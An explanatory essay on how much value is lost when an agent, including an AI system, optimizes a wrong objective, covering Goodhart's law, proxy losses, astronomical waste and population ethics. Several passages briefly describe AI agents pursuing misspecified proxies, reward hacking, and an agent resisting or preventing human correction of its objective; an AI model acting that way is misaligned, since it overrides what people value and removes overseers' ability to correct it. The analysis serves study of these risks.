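# How Large Can the Loss from Optimizing the Wrong Objective Be?

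## The question and how loss is measured

The loss from optimizing a wrong objective is the value that people forgo when an agent pursues a goal different from what they care about. The agent can be a person, a firm, a government or an AI system. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives the example of a university department that maximizes its publication count. The department may end up flooding the journals with variants of a single paper while its research gets worse. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers study such cases and disagree about how large the loss can be. On one view, a slight error in the goal of a powerful agent would lose people nearly everything of value. On another, the loss is a tolerable share of what was possible, or it stops growing once people have enough of what they want. This disagreement is hard to follow, let alone settle, without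 a way to quantify the loss.

### Utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When an act's outcome is uncertain, its expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, and a dry walk with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because the walker stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Optimizing a utility function means picking the option with the highest expected utility, so an optimizer with these utilities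 takes the umbrella. The more optimization power an agent has, the more likely it makes the outcomes its objective ranks highest.

The numbers represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. If 0, 5 and 10 are replaced with 2, 4 and 8, the three outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4 for taking it. The gaps are also needed to measure the size of a loss. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), explains that the standard axioms about preference determine a utility function only up to changes of zero point and unit.

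True utility is a function that ranks outcomes by what people value. Whether a single such function exists is in dispute. There may be no good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's, yet a utility function requires one. Comparing utility between people is equally difficult, since Alice's preferences and Bob's have no common unit. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that there is some correct way to trade off goods, because the problem he studies arises even then.

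### Why the objective differs from what people value

A proxy is the function an agent optimizes in place of true utility. Step count is a proxy for health, and GDP is a proxy for welfare. Neth distinguishes several ways a proxy can differ from true utility. It may omit some of the features that matter. It may combine all of them in too simple a formula, such as an unweighted sum when the right weights are unknown. Or it may measure a different feature that people expect to rise and fall with what they want.

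Most of these departures begin because some of what the designer wants is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the designer of an online content recommendation system who cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designer has the system optimize only revenue and engagement quality. A designer can avoid writing the objective by hand by learning it from human data, but a learned objective often fails on behaviour unlike anything in its training data (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, *Correlated Proxies*).

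In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, an objective that is safe for a very capable agent to pursue would have to encode a prohibitive number of bits about what people want. Their basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, a strong assumption that they relax only in part. Even a designer who measured everything could go wrong by rewarding a means as though it were an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy differs from the true reward only at a state on the way to the goal, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. An agent that maximizes this proxy stays in that state.

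Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, points out another difference between AI systems and human agents. Shareholders and managers both know roughly what a successful company is, and they use the share price as a proxy because success is hard to measure. With an AI system, the designers' goal is hard even to define, and the proxy is the system's whole motivation, whereas for the manager it was a check on performance.

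Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once someone optimizes it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with reformulating it and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Laidlaw and colleagues reproduced the effect in a traffic simulator. Under ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but when they trained autonomous cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes were worse than under a standard model of human drivers. The law does not specify how bad the outcome will be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak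 form, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, in which the correlation between measure and goal vanishes at the extreme while the goal keeps rising, so a broken correlation does not prove that there is a loss.

### Wrong, uncertain and fuzzy objectives

An objective is misspecified when it ranks some outcomes differently from true utility. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the same test, which is whether the proxy preserves the true order of preference. A proxy that doubles every utility keeps that order, so it is not misspecified. Swapping two outcomes does make a proxy misspecified, but it causes no loss if the agent could never reach either of them. We therefore can't infer the size of the loss from misspecification alone.

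Value uncertainty means not knowing which values are right. Armstrong imagines a robot crossing a room full of unfamiliar objects, some of which people would hate to see crushed. The robot can estimate how many such objects people usually care about and choose a cautious route. If somebody tells it which ones matter, it is no longer uncertain.

With a fuzzy objective, no such information exists. Armstrong's follow-up post, *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, describes a person who has never thought about population ethics, the branch of ethics that compares populations of different sizes. A hundred simulations introduce the person to the subject in slightly different ways. The person comes to favour the largest total well-being in 45 of them, the highest average in 15, and a compromise in 40. There is nothing more to learn about the person's potential opinions,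 but somebody still has to decide what to do with them. One option is to round the result to the most frequent view. Another is to permanently optimize a weighted mix of all three, which is a fuzzy objective. An agent with this objective can at first look exactly like an uncertain one, but it keeps splitting its resources among the candidates whatever it learns. For this reason, the commenter Wei Dai objected in 2019 that a fuzzy objective could carry an "astronomically high opportunity cost".

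### Ideal loss and actual loss

Neth proposes two measures of what a proxy costs. Write u for true utility, s₀ for the state the world starts in, and p for the feasible state that scores highest on the proxy. Then:

ideal loss = (highest u of any feasible state) − u(p)

actual loss = u(s₀) − u(p)

Ideal loss compares the result with the best feasible state, while actual loss compares it with the starting state and is negative if the agent improved matters. Since the starting state is feasible, the ideal loss is never smaller than the actual loss. The difference between them is how far the starting state fell short of the best feasible one. Ideal loss is also the most it is worth giving up to find and maximize the true utility function. When several states tie for the top score on the proxy, Neth suggests a worst-case analysis that uses the one with the lowest true utility.

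Other authors define "leaving things alone" differently. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the result with that of a base policy, an existing way of acting such as ordinary human driving. Marklund and colleagues use contemporary value, the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the world or about people's preferences. In their example, an electricity provider owns a superintelligent coding agent. If the agent does nothing, the provider still runs its grid as people run it today. Because a policy plays out over time, these baselines can differ from the starting state if the world would have improved or declined without the agent.

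Neth's example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is their sum, x + y. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Neither good can fall below 0. Each extra unit of a good doubles the resources that good uses, so a moderate amount of both uses few resources and a large amount of one uses many.

The best state divides the budget equally. With 2^x = 2^y = 10, both goods are at about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure and the agent maximizes happiness alone. Any beauty above zero uses budget that could go to happiness, so the agent lowers y to 0. That still uses 2^0 = 1 of the budget, and the remaining 19 goes to x. The final state is about (4.25, 0), with a true utility of about 4.25. The ideal loss is 6.644 − 4.248, or about 2.40.

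The actual loss depends on where the world began, even when the agent, the proxy and the final state are the same. If it began at (3, 3), true utility was 6, so people lose 1.75. If it began at (2, 2), true utility was 4, so the actual loss is −0.25, a small gain.

As the agent optimizes the proxy, true utility can first rise and then fall. From (2, 2), the agent can raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, since 2^4 + 2^2 is exactly 20, and true utility rises from 4 to 6. After that, the agent can gain happiness only by reducing beauty, and the last quarter of a unit of happiness requires giving up both remaining units of beauty. Someone who judged the proxy by the first stage would have thought it excellent.

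The size of these losses depends on the utility scale as well as on the ranking of states. Neth also considers a squashed version of the same true utility, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks the states the same way but never rises above 1. On that scale the ideal loss shrinks to about 0.013. The sign of the actual loss stays the same, because it depends only on which of two states is better. Calling the loss large or small requires a further assumption about how much better one outcome is than another.

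### What "bounded" can mean

A loss can be bounded in the sense that it stays below a fixed ceiling however much resources or optimization power grow, but that ceiling may still be high. Marklund and colleagues limit true reward to between −1 and 1, so no loss can exceed 2, yet they still derive catastrophe because that range includes the full drop in reward from today's world to a ruined one.

People also use the word for a loss that takes only a small share of the attainable value. Calculating a share requires a zero point, and utility scales have no built-in one. The 2022 encyclopedia entry describes Bartha's remedy, which is to measure the ratio of two utilities from a base point worse than both. The choice of base point greatly affects the result. The happiness proxy secures 64% of the attainable value when measured from (0, 0), but 9% of the attainable improvement when measured from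 (2, 2).

Or "bounded" may mean that people end up no worse off than today, so that the actual loss is zero or negative.

These claims come apart as soon as the budget in Neth's example rises above 20. Shares in the table are measured from (0, 0).

| Budget | Best attainable | Reached with the proxy | Ideal loss | Share lost | Actual loss from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 36% | 1.75 |
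| 1,000 | 17.93 | 9.96 | 7.97 | 44% | −3.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 37.86 | 19.93 | 17.93 | 47% | −13.93 |

The ideal loss has no upper limit, the share lost gradually rises towards one half, and any budget above 65 leaves people better off than they were at (3, 3). The loss can therefore be unbounded even though the outcome is an improvement on today.

In a finite universe, every loss is finite. An agent can misspend only the resources it can reach, and even the totals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated for the reachable universe are finite. A real-valued utility function excludes outcomes of infinite worth in any case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under stated conditions, optimizing an incomplete objective leaves people "arbitrarily worse off". This means that the neglected goods can fall lower and lower across a family of cases, though the loss in each case is finite. The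 question is how the loss scales with resources. A thousandfold increase in resources might leave it unchanged or multiply it by a thousand. In the table, raising the budget from 1,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies the ideal loss by 2.25.

The size of the loss depends on the resources at stake, how value grows with them, the kind of error in the objective, what the misdirected resources are still worth, and how hard the agent optimizes. The budget represents the resources. The loss rises slowly in the table because each doubling of a large budget adds only about two units to the best attainable total. If value grew in proportion to resources, a fixed percentage loss would grow as fast as the resources did. The kind of error also matters. At a budget of 20, an agent that maximized 2x + y, counting happiness double, would lose only 0.17, while the agent that leaves beauty out loses 2.40. The misdirected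 resources keep some worth because people value happiness; if people cared only about beauty, the same final state would be worth nothing to them. An agent that optimized less hard, starting at (2, 2) and stopping at (4, 2) before it began to trade beauty away, would have left an ideal loss of 0.64.

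## How much there is to lose

A university department that pursues the wrong objective can misspend little more than salaries and research grants. The highest estimates of the loss from a wrong objective depend on the possibility that an agent able to send spacecraft to other stars might control a large part of the universe. These are estimates of ideal loss, whereas the actual loss cannot exceed the value of today's world unless the agent produces something worse than an empty universe.

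### Bostrom's argument

Stars radiate energy into empty space, and nobody can collect it afterwards. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many human lives this energy could support. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it contains about ten trillion (10^13) stars.

An average star might sustain about 10^10 biological humans, slightly more than now live on Earth, so the supercluster could hold 10^23 at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay prevents 10^23 lives. A century has about three billion seconds, and Bostrom rounded the result to 10^14 lives per second. He also made an estimate for minds that run on computers, assuming that a computer drawing on one star's energy could perform 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10^17. One star could then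 run 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38, so delay would prevent 10^38 lives per century, or about 10^29 per second. This is 10^15 times the biological estimate, and it holds only if a simulated brain has experiences, as a living one does.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though these figures seem to call for reaching space as fast as possible. For a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being, whether humanity ever settles space matters far more than when it starts. An existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, would prevent nearly everything that could have followed.

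Suppose the settled region would produce value at a steady rate for T years. A delay of d years loses d/T of the total value, while a probability p of catastrophe loses a fraction p in expectation. These losses are equal when d = p × T. For p = 1% and a future of one billion years, d is 10 million years. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

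The totals are larger for larger regions of space. Bostrom later estimated that humanity could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, enough for about 10^35 biological lives or 10^58 digital ones, according to an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. Because the totals are so uncertain, it is easier to compare losses as fractions of the total.

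### Late use and flawed use

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from using resources late. Later writers mostly use it for the loss from never using them or using them badly, and the EA Forum's *astronomical waste* entry suggests calling this second idea "astronomical stakes". A misspecified objective causes bad use, because the agent may settle every galaxy without delay but fill them with things people do not want, or want much less than the alternatives.

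The loss from late use depends on how quickly galaxies move out of reach. Ord (2021) calculated this in *The Edges of Our Universe*, using the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. A signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, the farthest of which are now about 16.5 billion light years away. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, which removes roughly three galaxies. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years 2%, and a billion years 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own group would remain within reach. The proportions lost to delay are nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. They would change if the expansion were not accelerating, and Ord notes that some evidence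 casts doubt on the standard model.

An older, rougher estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano is half as large, at one part in ten billion a year. He reasoned that the universe has existed for about ten billion years, so its resources are unlikely to decay much faster than that. The EA Forum entry uses his figure to compare a decade of delay with a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe. The delay loses about a billionth of the attainable value, and the risk loses a thousandth in expectation, which is about a million times as much.

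Flawed use of the galaxies also loses far more value than delay. On Ord's figures, a flaw that removed 1% of the value in every galaxy would be as bad as waiting 50 million years. A year's delay would be worth it if it improved what a civilization achieved in each galaxy by one part in five billion. Ord had already concluded in *The precipice* (2020) that the relative loss is what matters, so receding galaxies are no reason for a desperate rush.

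This comparison assumes that the flaw lasts. If people could take back control after a million years and the resources were still there, they would lose about as much from even a completely worthless objective as from a million-year delay, or 0.02%. The loss would be permanent if the agent had used up the stars by then or could prevent people from correcting it.

### Converting a certain loss into a risk

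Suppose the future would be worth V if all went well and nothing if a catastrophe occurred. If an agent's objective is flawed everywhere and forever, and the flaw removes a fraction f of the value, (1 − f)V remains for certain. If the future is instead perfect except for a probability p of catastrophe, its expected value is (1 − p)V. These are equal when p = f, so for someone who maximizes expected value, losing a fraction f for certain is exactly as bad as a probability f of losing everything.

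Two corrections apply in practice. First, the flaw matters only if civilization survives. If the chance of survival is 80%, a flaw that would lose 10% of the value has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10% = 8%, which is as bad as adding 8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Second, a catastrophe may leave some value behind. If it leaves a share c of V, the equivalent probability is f/(1 − c), so with c = 20%, a guaranteed loss of 10% is as bad as a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is worse than nothing, c is negative and the equivalent probability is lower.

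The table assumes that catastrophe leaves nothing. The last column uses Ord's figures and also assumes that value grows in proportion to the number of galaxies, which many people dispute.

| Certain loss of the future's value | Equal chance of losing everything | Equal added risk if survival is 80% likely | Delay with the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.8 points | about 50 million years |
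| 10% | 10% | 8 points | about 500 million years |
| 50% | 50% | 40 points | between 1 and 10 billion years |

By this rule, losing a tenth of an immense future is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of extinction, even though what remains is still immense. Ord has put the total existential risk for this century at about one in six, so an objective certain to waste a sixth of the future would do as much harm in expectation as all of that risk together. The rule does not hold for people who are averse to risk, because they would rather give up 10% for certain than accept a 10% chance of losing everything.

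### Losses short of catastrophe

In 2013 Bostrom turned his argument into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. A lasting loss of 10% would probably still leave an OK outcome, so the rule gives it no weight. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agreed with Bostrom that the far future matters most but denied that reducing existential risk is the only important way to affect it. He argued that the argument from astronomical numbers applies equally to every "trajectory change", his term for a lasting change in how the future unfolds. Preventing extinction is an extreme example, and the US Constitution is a smaller one, because its framers could easily have written a different document and later generations have found it hard to amend. Extinction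 is a bigger problem than slightly worse social norms, but he pointed out that people may be able to do more about the norms.

Bostrom replied that being locked into a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He conceded that the concept is less useful if futures vary continuously from good to bad than if they fall into two groups, very good and very bad. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best course over time. In that case, a small flaw would eventually disappear and the loss would be slight.

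*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) separates the two kinds of effect with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript b marks what happens by default and x what happens after some action. The action's total effect is then

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the gain from changing the risk, and the second is the gain from changing how good a surviving civilization is. In the paper's example, governments could form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but also entrench authoritarian control and lower the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. If K_b is 1, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. Forming the world government would therefore lower the expected value of the future by 4% of V, but someone following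 Maxipok would still form it.

The same paper disputes Bostrom's suggestion that good civilizations converge. An immortal dictator could learn what is morally valuable and not care, or could choose never to learn it to keep his present preferences. An agent that optimizes a fixed proxy has a similar reason not to converge, because changing its objective would usually lower its score on its current one. The paper also answers the objection that the effects of small changes disappear over long periods, arguing that advanced AI could make values, institutions and the distribution of power effectively permanent within this century.

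### Whether missing lives are a loss

Bostrom counts every life that never begins as a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and a person who never exists loses nothing. The 10^38 lives per century would then not count as a loss, and the stakes would be limited to what people who exist now or will exist anyway could lose.

This view also reverses the priority of safety over speed, because existing people die while they wait. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people alive today might gain enormously long lives if the technology arrived in time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) modeled that trade-off for AI systems far more capable than any human and found that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the simplest model, launching such a system raises existing people's life expectancy unless the chance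 of catastrophe exceeds 97%. For that to hold, success would have to lengthen their remaining lives more than thirtyfold. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *full speed ahead* that he finds the paper's case for haste abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom himself has said that 97% is not an acceptable risk, since the simple model ignores how gains are distributed. He has also said that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as the whole truth.

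Flawed use can still be an enormous loss even if lives that never come to exist do not count. Beckstead argued this in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (2014), starting from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves its descendants much worse off for many centuries after that. The choice changes who meets whom and when they have children, so these descendants would not have existed if the community had conserved. Nearly everyone thinks the community chose wrongly, even though it harmed none of them.

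Beckstead drew a "Principle of Scale" from this: giving N future people a better life than others would have had in their place is N times as good as doing so for one person. Someone who cares only about average well-being can accept the principle, because it compares populations of the same size. If an objective leaves a vast population living badly when it could have lived well, the loss is vast too. The principle does not apply if the objective leaves no people at all, so someone who holds the person-affecting view can again deny that most of the loss is real.

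Commenters doubted that the principle holds for astronomical numbers. Many theories of population ethics reject it, and people's reasons for accepting it in ordinary cases may not apply in strange ones. Beckstead granted that it might break down but saw no compelling reason why it should. The principle would break down if, as some philosophers hold, each additional life adds less value than the one before.

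Discounting future well-being also shrinks the stakes. If well-being counts for 1% less with each year that passes, a steady stream of value lasting forever is worth only about 100 times its first year. Even if the settled volume grew with the cube of time, 99% of its discounted value would fall within the first thousand years. A year's delay would lose about 1% of the total, compared with Ord's figure of one part in five billion, so it would be as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. The discount rate would have to be as low as about a billionth a year for value billions of years away to count for much.

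The usual reply is that economists have good reasons to discount money, because it earns interest and matters less to richer people, but that these reasons don't apply to well-being itself. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would outweigh about 20,000 equally painful deaths a thousand years from now. Uncertainty about whether future people will exist is a better reason to give the future less weight, and it has the same mathematical effect as discounting.

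### Whether people could reach and keep so much

Settling other galaxies may be impossible. Ord points out that spacecraft would have to survive millions of years in intergalactic space and still be able to slow down and build an outpost. The reachable volume also grows with the cube of the spacecraft's speed, so at a tenth of the speed of light, a civilization could reach only a thousandth of the matter available at light speed.

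The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), considers an even slower expansion, in which human colonists take a thousand years to fill a planet before moving on to a star five light years away. The frontier then advances at 0.5% of the speed of light. If galaxies were evenly spread, about 2,500 of the 20 billion would be within reach, although Ord warns that at such speeds the result depends heavily on which galaxies are nearby. Thorstad's colonists emigrate because their planet has become crowded, but machines with an objective that rewards expansion would not need to wait for crowding.

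The loss could also be smaller if other civilizations would use the resources we left. Bostrom remarked in 2003 that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that nobody else would have settled it first. A recent post listed under the Alignment Forum's *Astronomical Waste* tag claims in its title that other civilizations would recover at least 84% of our cosmic resources. If so, and if they used them as well as we would, human extinction would waste at most 16%. A misdirected agent that spread through the same region could waste more, because it would occupy galaxies others might have used well. The size of the loss would then depend heavily on what the agent's own projects are worth. The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, Earth-originating intelligence could still spread across the universe, so the disaster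 would not be astronomical in Bostrom's sense.

Even if humanity never settles space, the number of future lives is large if the future is long. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, note that humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammalian species, and that the Earth may remain habitable for about a billion years. If a billion people lived on Earth throughout those billion years, there would be 10^16 lives of a century each. A permanent flaw that reduced the value of those lives by 1% would be as bad as losing 10^14 of them.

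Thorstad objects that such totals ignore the risk that humanity goes extinct along the way. If the risk is r per century, the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is about (1 − r)/r when the future could be long. That is 4 centuries at a risk of 20%, 99 at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%. Multiplying by the number of people each region could support per century gives his revised totals:

| Scenario | Lives if nothing goes wrong | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% |
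|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, one billion people | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

The Milky Way figures are generous because they are based on a full galaxy from the first century. Longtermists, who hold that the effects of our choices on the far future matter most, often put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so the 20% column reflects their estimates.

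Thorstad finds a related mistake in Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth 10^8 lives. Bostrom multiplies 10^16 lives by a probability of 10^-8. But for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to fall to about two in a million. So a cut in total risk that sounds tiny would require making every century about a hundred thousand times safer than longtermists think this one is. Thorstad adds that people today have little control over risks a million centuries away.

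These corrections can change practical conclusions. Thorstad reworked an analysis of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. The original analysis's most favourable estimate was $0.125 per year of life saved. The cost rises to $250 if the total extinction risk is 20% per century and the programme works only in the present century. That is above the roughly $100 he takes as the benchmark for good global health programmes.

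In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies that the risk may not stay constant. Humanity might reach a state in which extinction is almost impossible, and even a low probability of this keeps the expected number of future lives very large. With a 1% chance that a billion people live safely on Earth for the full billion years, the expected total is at least 10^14 lives, or 25,000 times the figure for a constant risk of 20%. Thorstad largely sets aside the hypothesis that risk will soon fall to a permanently low level, and the disagreement about the totals depends mostly on how likely that is. The reply also relies on a small chance of an enormous gain, and some people reject expected value as a guide in such cases for that reason.

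Background risk reduces the size of the future but doesn't change the fraction that a permanently flawed objective wastes. An objective that wastes 10% of all later value does so whether humanity lasts four centuries or ten million. If the agent itself made civilization safer, there would be more value to lose, so the same flaw would waste more in absolute terms.

Thorstad's last objection is that people may not fill the space available. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Groups with high fertility, or technology that makes raising children easier, might reverse the decline, but fertility is falling in those groups too, and decades of labour-saving technology have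 not raised it elsewhere. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of this objection, although Bostrom's highest estimates consist entirely of them, and their numbers need not follow human birth rates. If the human population stays small and digital minds prove impossible or worthless, people would leave most of the universe unused anyway. An agent that misused it would then take little that people were going to use, even if the ideal loss remained astronomical.

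## How value grows with resources

An agent that diverts 99% of the galaxies within reach destroys 99% of the attainable value only if value grows in proportion to resources. If each further galaxy adds less value than the one before, the remaining 1% may be enough for most of what people want. Bostrom assumes proportional growth in his totals, because he counts lives and treats each as worth the same.

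### Four curves

Let r be the resources that go to what people want, and suppose the rest do neither good nor harm. Four simple functions illustrate the main possibilities:

- linear: u = r
- square root: u = √r
- logarithm: u = ln r
- satiable: u = 1 − e^(−r/k)

On the linear curve, the millionth galaxy adds as much value as the first. On the square-root curve, doubling the value takes four times the resources. On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, so value keeps growing but more and more slowly. The satiable curve approaches a ceiling of 1 at a rate set by k, reaching 63% of the ceiling at r = k and over 99% at r = 5k.

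If people get a fraction x of the total resources R, they keep a share u(xR)/u(R) of the value. This share is x for the linear curve and √x for the square root. For the other two curves, it also depends on R. The logarithmic rows below describe the same resources in two ways, as 10^22 stars or as 20 billion galaxies.

| Curve | Value kept with 1% of resources | With 10% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
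| Linear | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Square root | 10% | 32% | 71% |
| Logarithm, measured in stars | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Logarithm, measured in galaxies | 81% | 90% | 97% |
| Satiable, R = k | 1.6% | 15% | 62% |
| Satiable, R = 10k | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| Satiable, R = 1,000k | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The logarithm of resources r is zero at r = 1, so the point where value is zero depends on the unit. If the unit were a tenth of all resources, keeping 10% would leave no value, and keeping 1% would leave −100% of the value of keeping everything. We can't set the zero at having no resources, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The function ln(1 + r/k) does start at zero, but someone has to choose k.

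The logarithmic loss itself is ln R − ln(xR) = −ln x, which does not depend on the unit. Losing 90% of the resources therefore lowers utility by 2.3 units whether the total is a planet or a universe. If the total grows a thousandfold and people still lose 90% of it, the loss grows a thousandfold on the linear curve and about 32-fold on the square-root curve. On the satiable curve, the loss shrinks towards zero once R is well above k. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, value also grows logarithmically in each good, but the loss had no limit because the agent left beauty a fixed minimum of resources rather than a fixed share.

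We can also tell which curve a person holds from the gambles they would accept. Someone with the square-root curve considers a guaranteed 10% of the resources as good as a gamble with a 32% chance of getting all of them and a 68% chance of getting nothing. Someone with the linear curve would give up the guarantee for any gamble with more than a 10% chance of getting them all.

### Arguments for linear and for diminishing value

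The simplest argument for linear value is that the values of lives can be added together, since a happy life doesn't become less happy when strangers in another galaxy are happy too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the Total View, on which each life gets a number for how good it is, positive for good lives and negative for bad ones, and the value of a population is the sum of these numbers. If twice the resources support twice as many lives of the same quality, they produce twice the value.

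Philosophers call a value function separable when each region contributes to the total independently of the others. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains in its essay series *Better Futures* that separability concerns value itself, not how useful resources are for producing it. For example, a larger civilisation might get more use from each star through specialisation and trade. The series assumes that such effects level out at very large scales, where one part of the universe is much like another.

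One argument that value is satiable is that ordinary human wants take few resources to meet. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, living on Earth or beyond it, who are all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. One star could supply such a society. If this future is nearly as good as a future can be, people could lose all but one of the 10^22 stars and keep almost all the value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes people who would think the future great if their own neighbourhood were as they wanted it and the rest of the universe contained nothing morally repugnant.

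Extra resources might also add less and less value because good things become repetitive. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, MacAskill compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent lives that differ greatly from one another. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He finds Variety better, but most theories of population ethics imply the opposite. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person would be an improvement. The result would have the same pattern of well-being as Homogeneity, so a theory based only on levels of well-being must rank the two equally, and must therefore rank Homogeneity above the original Variety.

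On the saturation view, the value from each kind of experience levels off towards a limit as such experiences become more numerous, and each experience also reduces how much value very similar ones can add. Total value is the sum over all possible kinds, minus a corresponding sum for bad experiences. The limit matters only when there are very many near-duplicates, so at ordinary scales the view agrees with the Total View.

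One objection, raised in *The reified referent*, is that a change that benefits no individual cannot make a world better. MacAskill's draft argues from choices within a single life. Someone who could live extraordinarily long would probably not choose to relive the best possible moment forever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. People who would choose repetition, or who think the boundaries between persons matter morally, have little reason to extend this conclusion from one life to many.

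Diminishing value of this kind limits the harm from losing resources, but it doesn't protect people from an agent that supplies only a few kinds of valuable experience. Suppose there are 100 equally important kinds, each with a satiable curve and resources of 10k. If an agent takes 90% of the resources for each kind, k remains for each, and people keep 63% of the value. If the agent instead spends everything on ten of the kinds, people get at most 10% of the value, however many resources it has.

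### Whether our universe is too small to care about

In 2014 Wei Dai asked whether the potential astronomical waste in our universe is too small to care about. He pictured his moral uncertainty as a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates. If the delegates could bargain before learning which universe they were in, those who value resources linearly would trade votes in small universes for votes in large ones.

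Suppose a universe with 1 unit of resources and another with 1,000 units are equally likely. A linear and a satiable theory each hold half the votes, and votes translate directly into resources. Both theories gain if the linear theory gives up its half of the small universe and raises its share of the large one to 99%. The linear theory's combined holdings across the two cases rise from 500.5 units to 990. The satiable theory, with k = 0.25, rises from 86% to 98% of its ceiling in the small universe, and it still has 10 units in the large one, far more than it can use.

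If our universe is one of the small ones, the theories that give little weight to astronomical waste would end up in control here. Dai still cared about the waste, even supposing that our universe could perform at most 10^120 computations, and he asked whether he should act as though his delegates had made the deal. In his 2018 follow-up, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he grants that a total utilitarian may have reasons not to accept this argument, and suggests looking for sources of value much larger than anything our universe could hold. Both lines of thought give someone with linear values a reason to regard even Bostrom's totals as small.

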